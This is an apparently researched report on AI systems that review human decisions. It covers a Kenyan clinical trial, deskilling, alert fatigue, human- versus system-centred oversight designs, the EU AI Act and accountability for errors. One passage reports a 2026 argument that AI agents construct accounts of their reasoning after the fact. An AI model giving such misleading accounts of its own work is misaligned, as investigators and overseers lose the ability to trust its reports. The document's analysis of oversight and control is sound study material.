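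The clinicians with the tool kept better records. Experts who read the notes from 2,000 visits rated their diagnoses, treatment plans and thoroughness higher, with odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high on each. But treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 per cent) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the result.

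The likeliest reason that the raw and adjusted figures point in different directions is the uneven spread of patients. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

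| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but appears to increase them overall because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic with sicker people. A few busy clinicians whose patients did badly could distort the raw figures in the same way. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is still consistent with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more.

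### What clinicians did with red alerts

Expert doctors also assessed the tool's advice in 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated it definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92 per cent in total. They rated it neutral in 40 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

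The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716. Even if those 716 included all 195 clinicians who followed the advice fully, they would also include at least 521 of the 805 who followed it partly or not at all. Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons that weren't in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the cases.

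These figures show how often a red alert was right, not how many mistakes the tool missed. In the 2025 study, which gives some idea of the misses, doctors found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow, and 34 per cent where it was green. The colours were informative, but a clinician who took green to mean the treatment was right would often have been mistaken, at least by these doctors' standards.

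### Why better notes did not bring measurably better health

The trial may have been too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, which was ambitious. If a third of failures come from treatment errors, and the tool prevents 13 per cent of those errors, failures would fall by only about 4 per cent, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 19. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, might take more than 100,000 patients.

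The measure also misses some benefits. A patient with a cold gets better with or without an unnecessary antibiotic, and untreated high blood pressure rarely causes trouble within 14 days. Good care can even look like failed treatment. In the 2025 study, patients sought care elsewhere after 12.3 per cent of visits where they received only appropriate medicines, but after 7.9 per cent of visits where they received inappropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may be more likely to report that treatment hasn't worked.

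A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy parts of its suggestions into the record, and the experts judged quality from the record. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, in the misuse of malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, and copying text into a record would not reduce that spending. However, the researchers chose the spending analysis after the trial, and the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 feverish patients, so neither result is conclusive.

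The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Its members worked alongside colleagues who used it and could have picked up their habits. Many had probably used it themselves, since the 2025 study ended four days before the trial began in the same network. If they learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

The trial's small size alone could explain the result even if care did improve, but it doesn't rule out the copying explanation. Penda could test that explanation by training actors to describe the same illness and sending them to clinicians with and without the tool. The actors could report what each clinician asked and prescribed, so the test wouldn't depend on the clinicians' notes.

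### Losing skill and gaining it

People who rely on a machine may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to point out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28 per cent of patients before and 22 per cent afterwards.

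The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it. The AI also marked growths while the doctor was still looking, so it was giving advice rather than reviewing a decision. A doctor who expects the AI to highlight growths may search less actively. An AI reviewer that waits for the person's decision leaves the first search to them, so it should do less damage to their ability to search.

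The evidence on review so far fits this expectation. Tennis officials did not become less accurate overall. Among clinicians at Penda who could see the tool's alerts, the share of visits with a red first verdict on at least one part fell from 45 to 35 per cent. The share stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among clinicians who could not see them. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. The share also fell when they counted only history-taking, so the fall was not just a result of earlier warnings improving later steps.

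But the study lasted only 11 weeks, and the tool was running throughout. Part of what clinicians learned may have been what to write to avoid an alert, and nobody has tested how they would do after a year if the software were removed. The later trial's researchers warn that long reliance on the tool could erode skills.

A good reviewer can also hide a loss of skill. Imagine clinicians who make mistakes in 10 visits out of 100, and a reviewer that gets 80 per cent of them corrected, leaving 2. If the clinicians' skills decline until they make mistakes in 15 visits, the reviewer leaves 3. That is still far fewer than before the clinic had the tool, but if the internet connection fails, all 15 mistakes reach patients. An organisation therefore has to track the decisions people make before the reviewer responds. Penda could use its silent mode to do this, by hiding the less serious warnings from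 a few clinicians for a week and seeing what they miss.

### Alert fatigue

Because of alert fatigue, a more sensitive reviewer can lead people to correct fewer mistakes. If a reviewer flags 60 of 100 mistakes and clinicians act on 80 per cent of those flags, they correct 48. If a lower threshold raises the number of flagged mistakes to 80, but the extra alerts lead clinicians to act on only half of them, they correct 40.

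Penda encountered several causes of alert fatigue. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of a section that the clinician was still writing, causing a string of pointless pop-ups. Engineers fixed that, but some complaints remained. One clinician reported red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said that the tool kept changing its approach. Resolving alerts also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

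Some clinicians in the trial did not act on alerts because they wrote up visits afterwards, so the patient might already have collected the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. The evidence doesn't show that fatigue led clinicians to ignore alerts. Fatigue would mean that they respond less as they see more alerts, but neither study reports this pattern, and in 2025 clinicians resolved more alerts once Penda began coaching them. False alarms are also a poor explanation, because 92 per cent of red alerts were sound.

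The coaching did not work on everyone. By the end of the 2025 study, the best tenth of clinicians resolved almost all of their red alerts. Those who left the most unresolved had started to get worse again, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost all interest in the tool. A better alert threshold would not help much with clinicians who no longer read the alerts.

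## Human-centred and system-centred designs for oversight

In *human-centred oversight*, a named person monitors the AI system, can overrule it and makes the final decision. *System-centred oversight* treats both people and machines as fallible parts, assigns each check to whichever part does it best, and judges the whole arrangement by its results. For example, if clinicians stop reading an AI reviewer's alerts, a clinic with human-centred oversight could give them more time, training and information until they make the final decision well, while a clinic with system-centred oversight could give that decision to someone or something else.

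In European policy, "human-centric" AI usually means AI that meets people's needs and protects their rights, which a system-centred design could also do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that in computer science, human-centred AI is a field of research on how people and machines can work together efficiently. Below, "human-centred" and "system-centred" have only the meanings given in the first paragraph.

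### The case for a person with the last word

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit, and her bank statements show more income than she declared. The extra money is a loan from her brother for a funeral. A clerk can phone her and learn this, but an AI system that reads only the file would flag a false declaration. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives conflicting income records as an example of a case that a welfare system should hand to a person. It also warns that automated systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle.

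People can also exchange reasons. If the clerk refuses the claim, the applicant can argue, and the clerk can accept a good argument and reject a bad one. Language models do this less reliably, since a confident user can talk them out of a correct finding. Finally, an official has a legal mandate to decide claims. Someone without that mandate would have no right to decide them, even if they got every one right.

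Final authority over a decision is of little use to someone who can't exercise it. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for an effective overseer. *Causal power* means being able to change what happens, which a claims clerk can't do if objections have no effect on the payment system. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the AI may have got wrong and how to correct it. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which a clerk on the two-hundredth file of the day may be too tired to do. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks, and a clerk whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly may want something else. An overseer can meet each condition to varying degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough.

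Steps that help with one condition can hurt another. If clerks must write a report whenever they overrule the AI, they may pay closer attention, but they may also let a wrong output stand to avoid writing one. An overseer with two jobs can face a similar conflict. A recruiter who has to check an AI's ranking for unfairness and also hire the strongest candidates may hesitate to invite someone the AI ranked low.

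*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single overseer to an organisation. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It separates the *task layer*, where the work gets done, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor the work and step in when needed. If radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans, they and the tool belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer, as does a safety officer who checks whether the tool is becoming less accurate. One person can have a role in both layers.

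Oversight can have several levels. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over days or weeks, which may lead to retraining the model or reorganising the work. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. At every level, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then watch what the intervention does. Monitoring works only if the right information reaches them and they notice and correctly interpret it. To intervene effectively, they need the authority and skill to act, and a useful action must still be possible.

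Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims an organisation might have. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI fails. *Error detection* requires the person to notice wrong outputs. *Synergy* requires the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template is useful for planning, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm.

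### The case for judging the whole arrangement

The nested layers in the Dagstuhl framework resemble a 1997 model by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, in which accident risk arises across six levels, from government and regulators, through companies and their managers, to staff and the work itself. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people at every level towards the edge of safe operation, and those at one level may not see that another has already used up the safety margin. Nancy Leveson, who had earlier helped to test the 27 independently written programs, argues that an engineered system can fail because of how its parts interact, even when each part works as its designers intended.

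The EDPS recounts the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing assumed that the software would handle routine adjustments and that the pilots would deal with anything unusual. But the pilots had little information about the software and inadequate training, and they struggled to overrule it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A supporter of human-centred oversight can fairly say that these pilots lacked epistemic access, so this was human-centred oversight done badly. On the system-centred view, Boeing's assumption about what pilots would do was part of the design and needed testing as much as the software did.

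The same reasoning counts against guaranteeing anyone the final decision. A benefits office exists to pay people what the law entitles them to. If its clerks introduce more errors than they correct when they overrule an AI system, letting them overrule it harms claimants. Human checks on AI have sometimes made medical diagnosis worse in the same way.

System-centred oversight is only as good as its definition of results. If a benefits office counts overpayments but not wrongful refusals, it will gradually turn away more people, including some who qualify. For some decisions, such as some criminal sentences, there is no standard for what counts as a mistake, so there may be no results to judge by.

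### Green's argument against human-oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks all three approaches fail, for reasons that fit into five steps:

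1. Governments defend the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions by promising that a person can correct them.
2. The promise protects people only if that person can usually tell when the algorithm is wrong.
3. Most people, including experts, can't reliably do this.
4. Policies that require human oversight therefore don't protect people from bad algorithms.
5. The policies do make bad algorithms look safe, and they let agencies and suppliers blame frontline staff for the harm.

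Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a remedy for the faults of algorithms.

Green's main example of the first step is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green sees a contradiction in allowing judges to use the score but not to let it change sentences, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some of them. The court has a partial defence, because a score can affect some sentences even if it didn't affect this one. But that doesn't explain how discretion would protect defendants from a bad score.

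The second step assumes that the overseer is there to catch errors. An official may also be there to listen to the applicant, or to consider something the algorithm leaves out. Green answers that algorithms interfere with this role as well. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

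Green's argument depends mostly on the third step, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong outputs more. Green also gives a general reason to expect failure, which goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Organisations adopt automation because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

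There are exceptions. Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the American physicians in the sepsis study chose better treatments than the AI that advised them. Sterz and colleagues describe a way of dividing the work that has raised accuracy on certain tasks, in which the machine produces a list of answers with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides, and if it has several, a person chooses. Bainbridge's point also applies less to objections that are easier to check than to think of. A clerk who failed to notice that a payslip counts a bonus twice can confirm it in seconds once someone points to the line.

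Green himself calls it promising to have people decide before they see the algorithm's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI support was incorrect, people who judged before seeing it came closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw it first. Seeing correct support first had no significant benefit in the larger experiment. These results support having the clerk decide first, but they don't show that clerks can then tell good objections from bad ones.

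Because of these exceptions, the fourth step holds for many policies but not for every arrangement. Green supports the fifth step with a set of striking cases. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the suppliers blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Such cases show that officials can use human oversight as an excuse, but they do not show how often it leads officials to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected.

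Green wants *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and then obtain public approval. This demand is sensible but lopsided, because it requires evidence that the algorithm and the official work well together but no evidence that the official works well alone. If unaided clerks wrongly refuse many claims, a long approval process also harms people, because the wrongful refusals continue in the meantime.

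### Distrust, control and appeals

Johann Laux, a legal scholar and co-author of the Dagstuhl framework, accepts much of this criticism but would keep human overseers. He would design their jobs assuming that they may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, an approach he calls *institutionalised distrust*. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections and courts exist in case officials abuse their power. Laux likewise wants overseers to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups, have limited powers, answer to the courts and work transparently. He applies this to people who influence a decision as it is made and to auditors who can only correct it later.

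*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which policies often confuse. Control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight, in the paper's narrower sense, either happens afterwards or consists of setting policy. It mostly finds failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid them in future. For example, a pop-up that stops a prescription is control, while a monthly audit of prescriptions is oversight. An audit that finds a dangerous pattern prevents nothing until someone changes how the clinic works, so preventive oversight always needs some form of control.

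The distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory inspector who rejects faulty products can be described as overseeing the production line, or as forming a controlled system together with it. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want it documented. They also note that a second look can catch an overseer's ordinary mistakes, but not a kind of failure that nobody understands. For example, adding reviewers to a benefits office won't help if they all misread the same regulation.

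*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting AI make the first decision and bringing in people only when someone appeals. This saves expensive expert time and directs people to unusual cases, where they may be most useful. For example, an algorithm that allocates kidneys may rightly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a person hearing an appeal could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, who is far from almost every donor. Designers can also learn from appeals which facts the algorithm lacks.

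Cohen and colleagues borrow several details from American courts. If the dispute is about a spot on an X-ray, where the AI may be the better judge, the reviewer should overturn the AI's finding only for clear error. If the dispute is about fairness, the reviewer can decide afresh. A central panel could look at many appeals together and find faults that would not show up in a single case. For example, one hospital algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them too little help.

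This design is weak because it relies on people to appeal. Green argues that many won't know how to, and that the harm may be done before anyone hears their appeal. Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistants for people who need help, although they also consider fees and penalties to discourage weak appeals. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs. Free help could teach more people how to appeal, but it can't make anyone appeal against a mistake in their own favour.

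### A benefits office under each design

Imagine an office whose clerks decide 1,000 claims a month and get 100 wrong, with 60 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful awards. An AI reviewer flags 80 of the 100 mistakes and 50 of the 900 correct decisions. The two designs might use it like this:

| | Human-centred office | System-centred office |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The clerk | The clerk, unless tests favour another order |
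| What the reviewer sees | The file and the clerk's decision and reasons | The file alone, then in a second run the decision and reasons |
| What the reviewer can do | Comment | Hold the decision |
| Who has the last word | The same clerk | A second clerk, who doesn't know which answer came from the AI |
| What the office logs | The flag, the clerk's response and the reason for it | The decision before and after review, both AI runs, the software version and any appeal |
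| What the office measures | Whether clerks have the time, knowledge and authority to judge flags, and how well they do | How many mistakes of each kind still reach claimants |

The human-centred office keeps the case with the clerk who has spoken to the applicant and may know something that isn't in the file. It asks the clerk for a short reason for accepting or rejecting a flag, so that rejecting one takes no more work than accepting it. A supervisor can overrule the clerk, but the AI can't. The system-centred office is designed to guard against the first clerk defending the original decision and the AI copying it, so it hides the decision from the AI at first and hides the source of each answer from a second clerk.

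If the first clerk accepts 60 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, the human-centred office corrects 48 mistakes and makes 5 new ones, leaving 57 mistakes. If the second clerk decides 90 per cent of flagged cases correctly, the system-centred office corrects 72 and makes 5 new ones, leaving 33. These rates are invented, and the real ones could favour the first clerk, who knows the applicant. A system-centred office would then have to return the final decision to that clerk.

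Both offices also need specialists to recheck some unflagged decisions. Of these 870 decisions, 20 are mistaken, so a random sample of 200 would contain four or five mistakes on average. Counting how often clerks overrule the reviewer is a poor substitute, because clerks would also agree with it often if it were nearly always right. Some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really checking it.

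The office can also test the arrangement by sending in invented claims that contain a trap, such as the payslip that counts a bonus twice, mixed with similar claims that contain none. Planting mistakes in a clerk's finished work is harder, because the clerk may remember deciding differently. Suppose 50 of the traps fool the clerk and the reviewer flags 40 of those mistakes. At the rates above, the human-centred office would correct 24 and the system-centred office 36, although the reviewer did equally well in both. The claims without traps show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. To test the clerks separately, the office can attach false warnings to correct decisions on invented claims and see which clerks change them. Specialists should also run the reviewer on real mistakes from old files, in case it misses the same kinds of mistakes as the staff.

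If the office adopted the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, the AI would decide every claim. It would make 70 mistakes, 20 on claims where it had failed to flag an error and 50 on claims where it had wrongly flagged a correct decision. Suppose 40 of these are wrongful refusals, a quarter of those applicants appeal, and the panel gets every appeal right. That leaves 60 mistakes, slightly more than in the human-centred office, but staff would do far less work. None of the 30 people who received a wrongful award would appeal. Appeals work better as an addition to either office than as its only human check.

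### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must either build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as setting a minimum standard, but Article 14 provides no test for whether an organisation meets it.

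Article 14 concerns people who oversee AI and doesn't require the office to check its clerks. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so it is compatible with much of the system-centred design. But an office would find it hard to justify an AI reviewer whose reversals nobody could undo. The final text omits an exception that the European Parliament had proposed for human interference that would increase the risk. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. An office where AI decided every claim would need to fit one of those exceptions.

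One of the four exemptions from the high-risk category in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this exemption narrowly and set three limits. The human assessment must be complete before the AI compares it with others. The AI may point out a discrepancy but may not derive criteria from past decisions and propose a new outcome. Nobody may change the original assessment because of the AI's finding without a proper human review of both the finding and the evidence behind the assessment.

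The guidelines include an example close to the benefits office. A system that looks for unusual patterns in past eligibility checks could be exempt if it serves only quality assurance and reporting, proposes no outcomes on live claims and doesn't evaluate staff. A reviewer that proposes granting a claim would not qualify. A separate exemption for systems that improve completed human work can cover software that flags errors or contradictions, provided the improvement doesn't alter anyone's rights or legal position. That condition is hard to apply to a benefits office, where correcting an error often means changing an award.

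A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, health or performance at work. An AI reviewer may well be profiling if it makes its own assessment of an applicant's finances or scores clerks. Developers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, but adding a person to the process is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category.

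The first of these exemptions favours a reviewer that compares a decision with earlier ones over one that works out the right answer from the rules, although a departure from past practice is usually weaker evidence of a mistake than a breach of a rule. An office that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would therefore have a reason to buy the less informative tool.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for systems like the benefits reviewer on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards. Developers who follow the published standards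 will be presumed to comply with the Act.

### Where the designs conflict and where they combine

In the benefits office, a person makes the final decision under both main designs, so the dispute is only about which person. The conflict is greater when the machine is accurate enough to make the final decision itself. Suppose a new version of the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 mistakes and only 5 of the 900 correct decisions. Reversing every flagged decision automatically would leave 15 mistakes. Sending the flags to the second clerk, who is right 90 per cent of the time, would leave about 20. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes would remove the clerk, while someone who thinks that a person must answer every claimant would accept the 5 extra mistakes. Aircraft makers have faced the same choice, and they differ on whether the pilot or the flight system can overrule the other.

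The two sides agree about the results but disagree about what else matters, so more data won't settle this. They can often agree on part of the work, though. The office could let the reviewer turn refusals into awards automatically, but require a clerk to look at the case before anyone loses money. An applicant who receives an unexpected award rarely needs to contest it with a person. This would allow some overpayments, so it suits small sums better than large ones. Ghanem, writing about software security, proposes five criteria for how far a machine should act alone: how serious the consequences are, whether someone can reverse the action, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether anybody has a motive to manipulate it. Most of these favour letting a machine correct a sum in a benefits claim, but they weigh against letting it accuse someone of fraud.

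People keep some tasks even in a thoroughly system-centred office. Ghanem lists accountability, the power to halt everything as a last resort, and authority over the standard that the machines apply. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a brother's loan counts as income, which depends partly on what the benefit is for. The office can't settle this by measuring results, because it needs the answer before it can count its mistakes.

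A human-centred office needs measurement to tell whether its clerks have the epistemic access that their role requires, and whether they use their final say to help claimants. An office can therefore give named people authority over the rules, appeals and the off switch, and use test results to decide who checks each routine claim. These people also need practice on routine claims, or they may eventually be unable to judge the difficult ones that reach them on appeal. So an office may have reason to leave some routine claims to its clerks even when the machine would decide them slightly better.

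## Who answers when a reviewed decision goes wrong

A clinician in Nairobi removes an antibiotic from a treatment plan after a red warning, and the patient, who needed it, ends up in hospital. The patient may want an explanation, a finding that somebody did wrong, and money for the hospital bill. *Accountability* is the duty to provide these things, and it does not always belong to the person who made the final decision.

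### Explaining, being judged and bearing consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a clinic, and a forum, such as a court or a medical council. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A clinic that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it isn't yet accountable in this sense if nobody can question it about them or penalise it.

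An AI reviewer can do part of the explaining by giving reasons a doctor can check. Its account of how it reached a warning is much less useful. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that AI agents construct such accounts afterwards, and that investigators should rely on records the surrounding software made at the time.

A medical council could also find that the warning was wrong, just as it could find that a thermometer was faulty. But the AI system can't bear the consequences, because it has no money or licence to lose. The clinic can withdraw or retrain it, but the clinic pays for that. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that American negligence law does not treat an AI system as a legal person. It can't be a defendant, so a court has to trace responsibility to a person or a company.

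### Four ways for a reviewed decision to go wrong

In a human-centred design, the doctor with the last word normally answers for the outcome. In a system-centred design, the clinic that arranged the checks answers to the patient, and staff answer to the clinic for their own part. The law of a particular country may divide things differently, but the two designs point to these people:

| What happened | Human-centred design | System-centred design |
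|---|---|---|
| The reviewer missed the doctor's mistake | The doctor | The clinic, and the doctor for any carelessness |
| The doctor ignored a correct warning | The doctor | The clinic, and the doctor if the reason was poor |
| The doctor gave way to a false warning | The doctor | The clinic, and the supplier if the tool did worse than promised |
| The reviewer reversed a good decision itself | Whoever gave it that power | The clinic, through the manager who approved automatic reversal |

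If a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy and the AI reviewer approves it, the doctor has still made the mistake, and the approval doesn't excuse it. But if the clinic's tests showed that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of such mistakes, the clinic knew that the reviewer would miss one in five. The clinic should be able to explain why it accepted that, but it may never be asked to if only the doctor is held responsible.

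If the reviewer flags the penicillin and the doctor prescribes it anyway, the doctor has more to explain. The doctor may have had a good reason, such as a later test that ruled out the allergy. Or the doctor may have dismissed the warning unread because it was the fortieth that day and 35 of the others were false. That is still a lapse, but the manager who set the threshold for warnings contributed to it.

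Under the human-centred design, blame falls most harshly on a doctor who gives in to a false warning, because the doctor was formally free to decide otherwise. Whether that blame is fair depends on whether the doctor could have discovered that the warning was false. If the warning was that similar patients did badly on the drug, the doctor may have had no way to check it during the visit. In that case, the doctor is mostly being blamed for trusting a tool that the clinic told staff to use.

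When the software automatically reverses a doctor's decision, the doctor bears the least responsibility. The manager who approved automatic reversals should have had evidence that they would correct more decisions than they spoiled. The doctor shares the blame only if the software reported the reversal in time for the doctor to undo it.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system left the person all six, four, two or only one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People who had only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two did not clearly differ from those with six.

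The people with one option also made the best decisions, so the arrangement that worked best left the overseer nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, which give people some choice but no influence over the outcome. For example, a doctor might be able to override the reviewer only by phoning a manager who never answers. The doctor may feel responsible for the result, but that doesn't make it fair to blame them.

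### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that learns from its surroundings. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

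*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this worry covers only one of four problems, the *culpability gap*, in which someone comes to harm and everyone involved has a good excuse. A *moral accountability gap* arises when a doctor can't tell a patient why the treatment changed because the doctor doesn't understand the warning either. A *public accountability gap* arises when a public body can't explain a decision to citizens because a private supplier's software shaped it. An *active responsibility gap* exists before any harm occurs if engineers and managers don't see preventing harm as their job.

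Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI did. They still think AI raises a new problem, partly because opaque software gives people new and sometimes legitimate excuses. If those excuses become routine, people have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

The culpability gap is narrower for an AI reviewer than Matthias's argument suggests. Nobody at a clinic can foresee which correct prescriptions the reviewer will flag, but a clinic that has tested it can foresee roughly how many in every hundred it will flag. A manager who switches it on knowing that rate has made a choice they can be asked to defend. A manager who switches it on without any tests is negligent in the ordinary sense.

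Some patients will still be harmed even when everyone chose reasonably, just as a good vaccine's known side effects harm a few people. These patients need compensation, but a fund or an insurer can pay them without finding anyone at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation.

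One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in one crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

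Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that they were acting on wrong information, which the designers and managers could have prevented.

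*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in medicine, where the nurse whose job is to catch a chatbot's errors gets the blame when it recommends an unsuitable medicine. In AI review, by contrast, the doctor made the original decision, so some of the blame does belong to the doctor if the reviewer misses a mistake or the doctor ignores a correct warning. The risk of a moral crumple zone is greatest when the doctor was right and a false warning changed the decision.

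Nguyen and colleagues measured how people redistribute blame when they can't assign it to a machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, for example by deleting a company's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and asked everyone to divide it again.

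One participant first gave 15 per cent to the AI, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 10 to the victim, and later gave the company 30, the user 45 and the victim 25. The company would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share.

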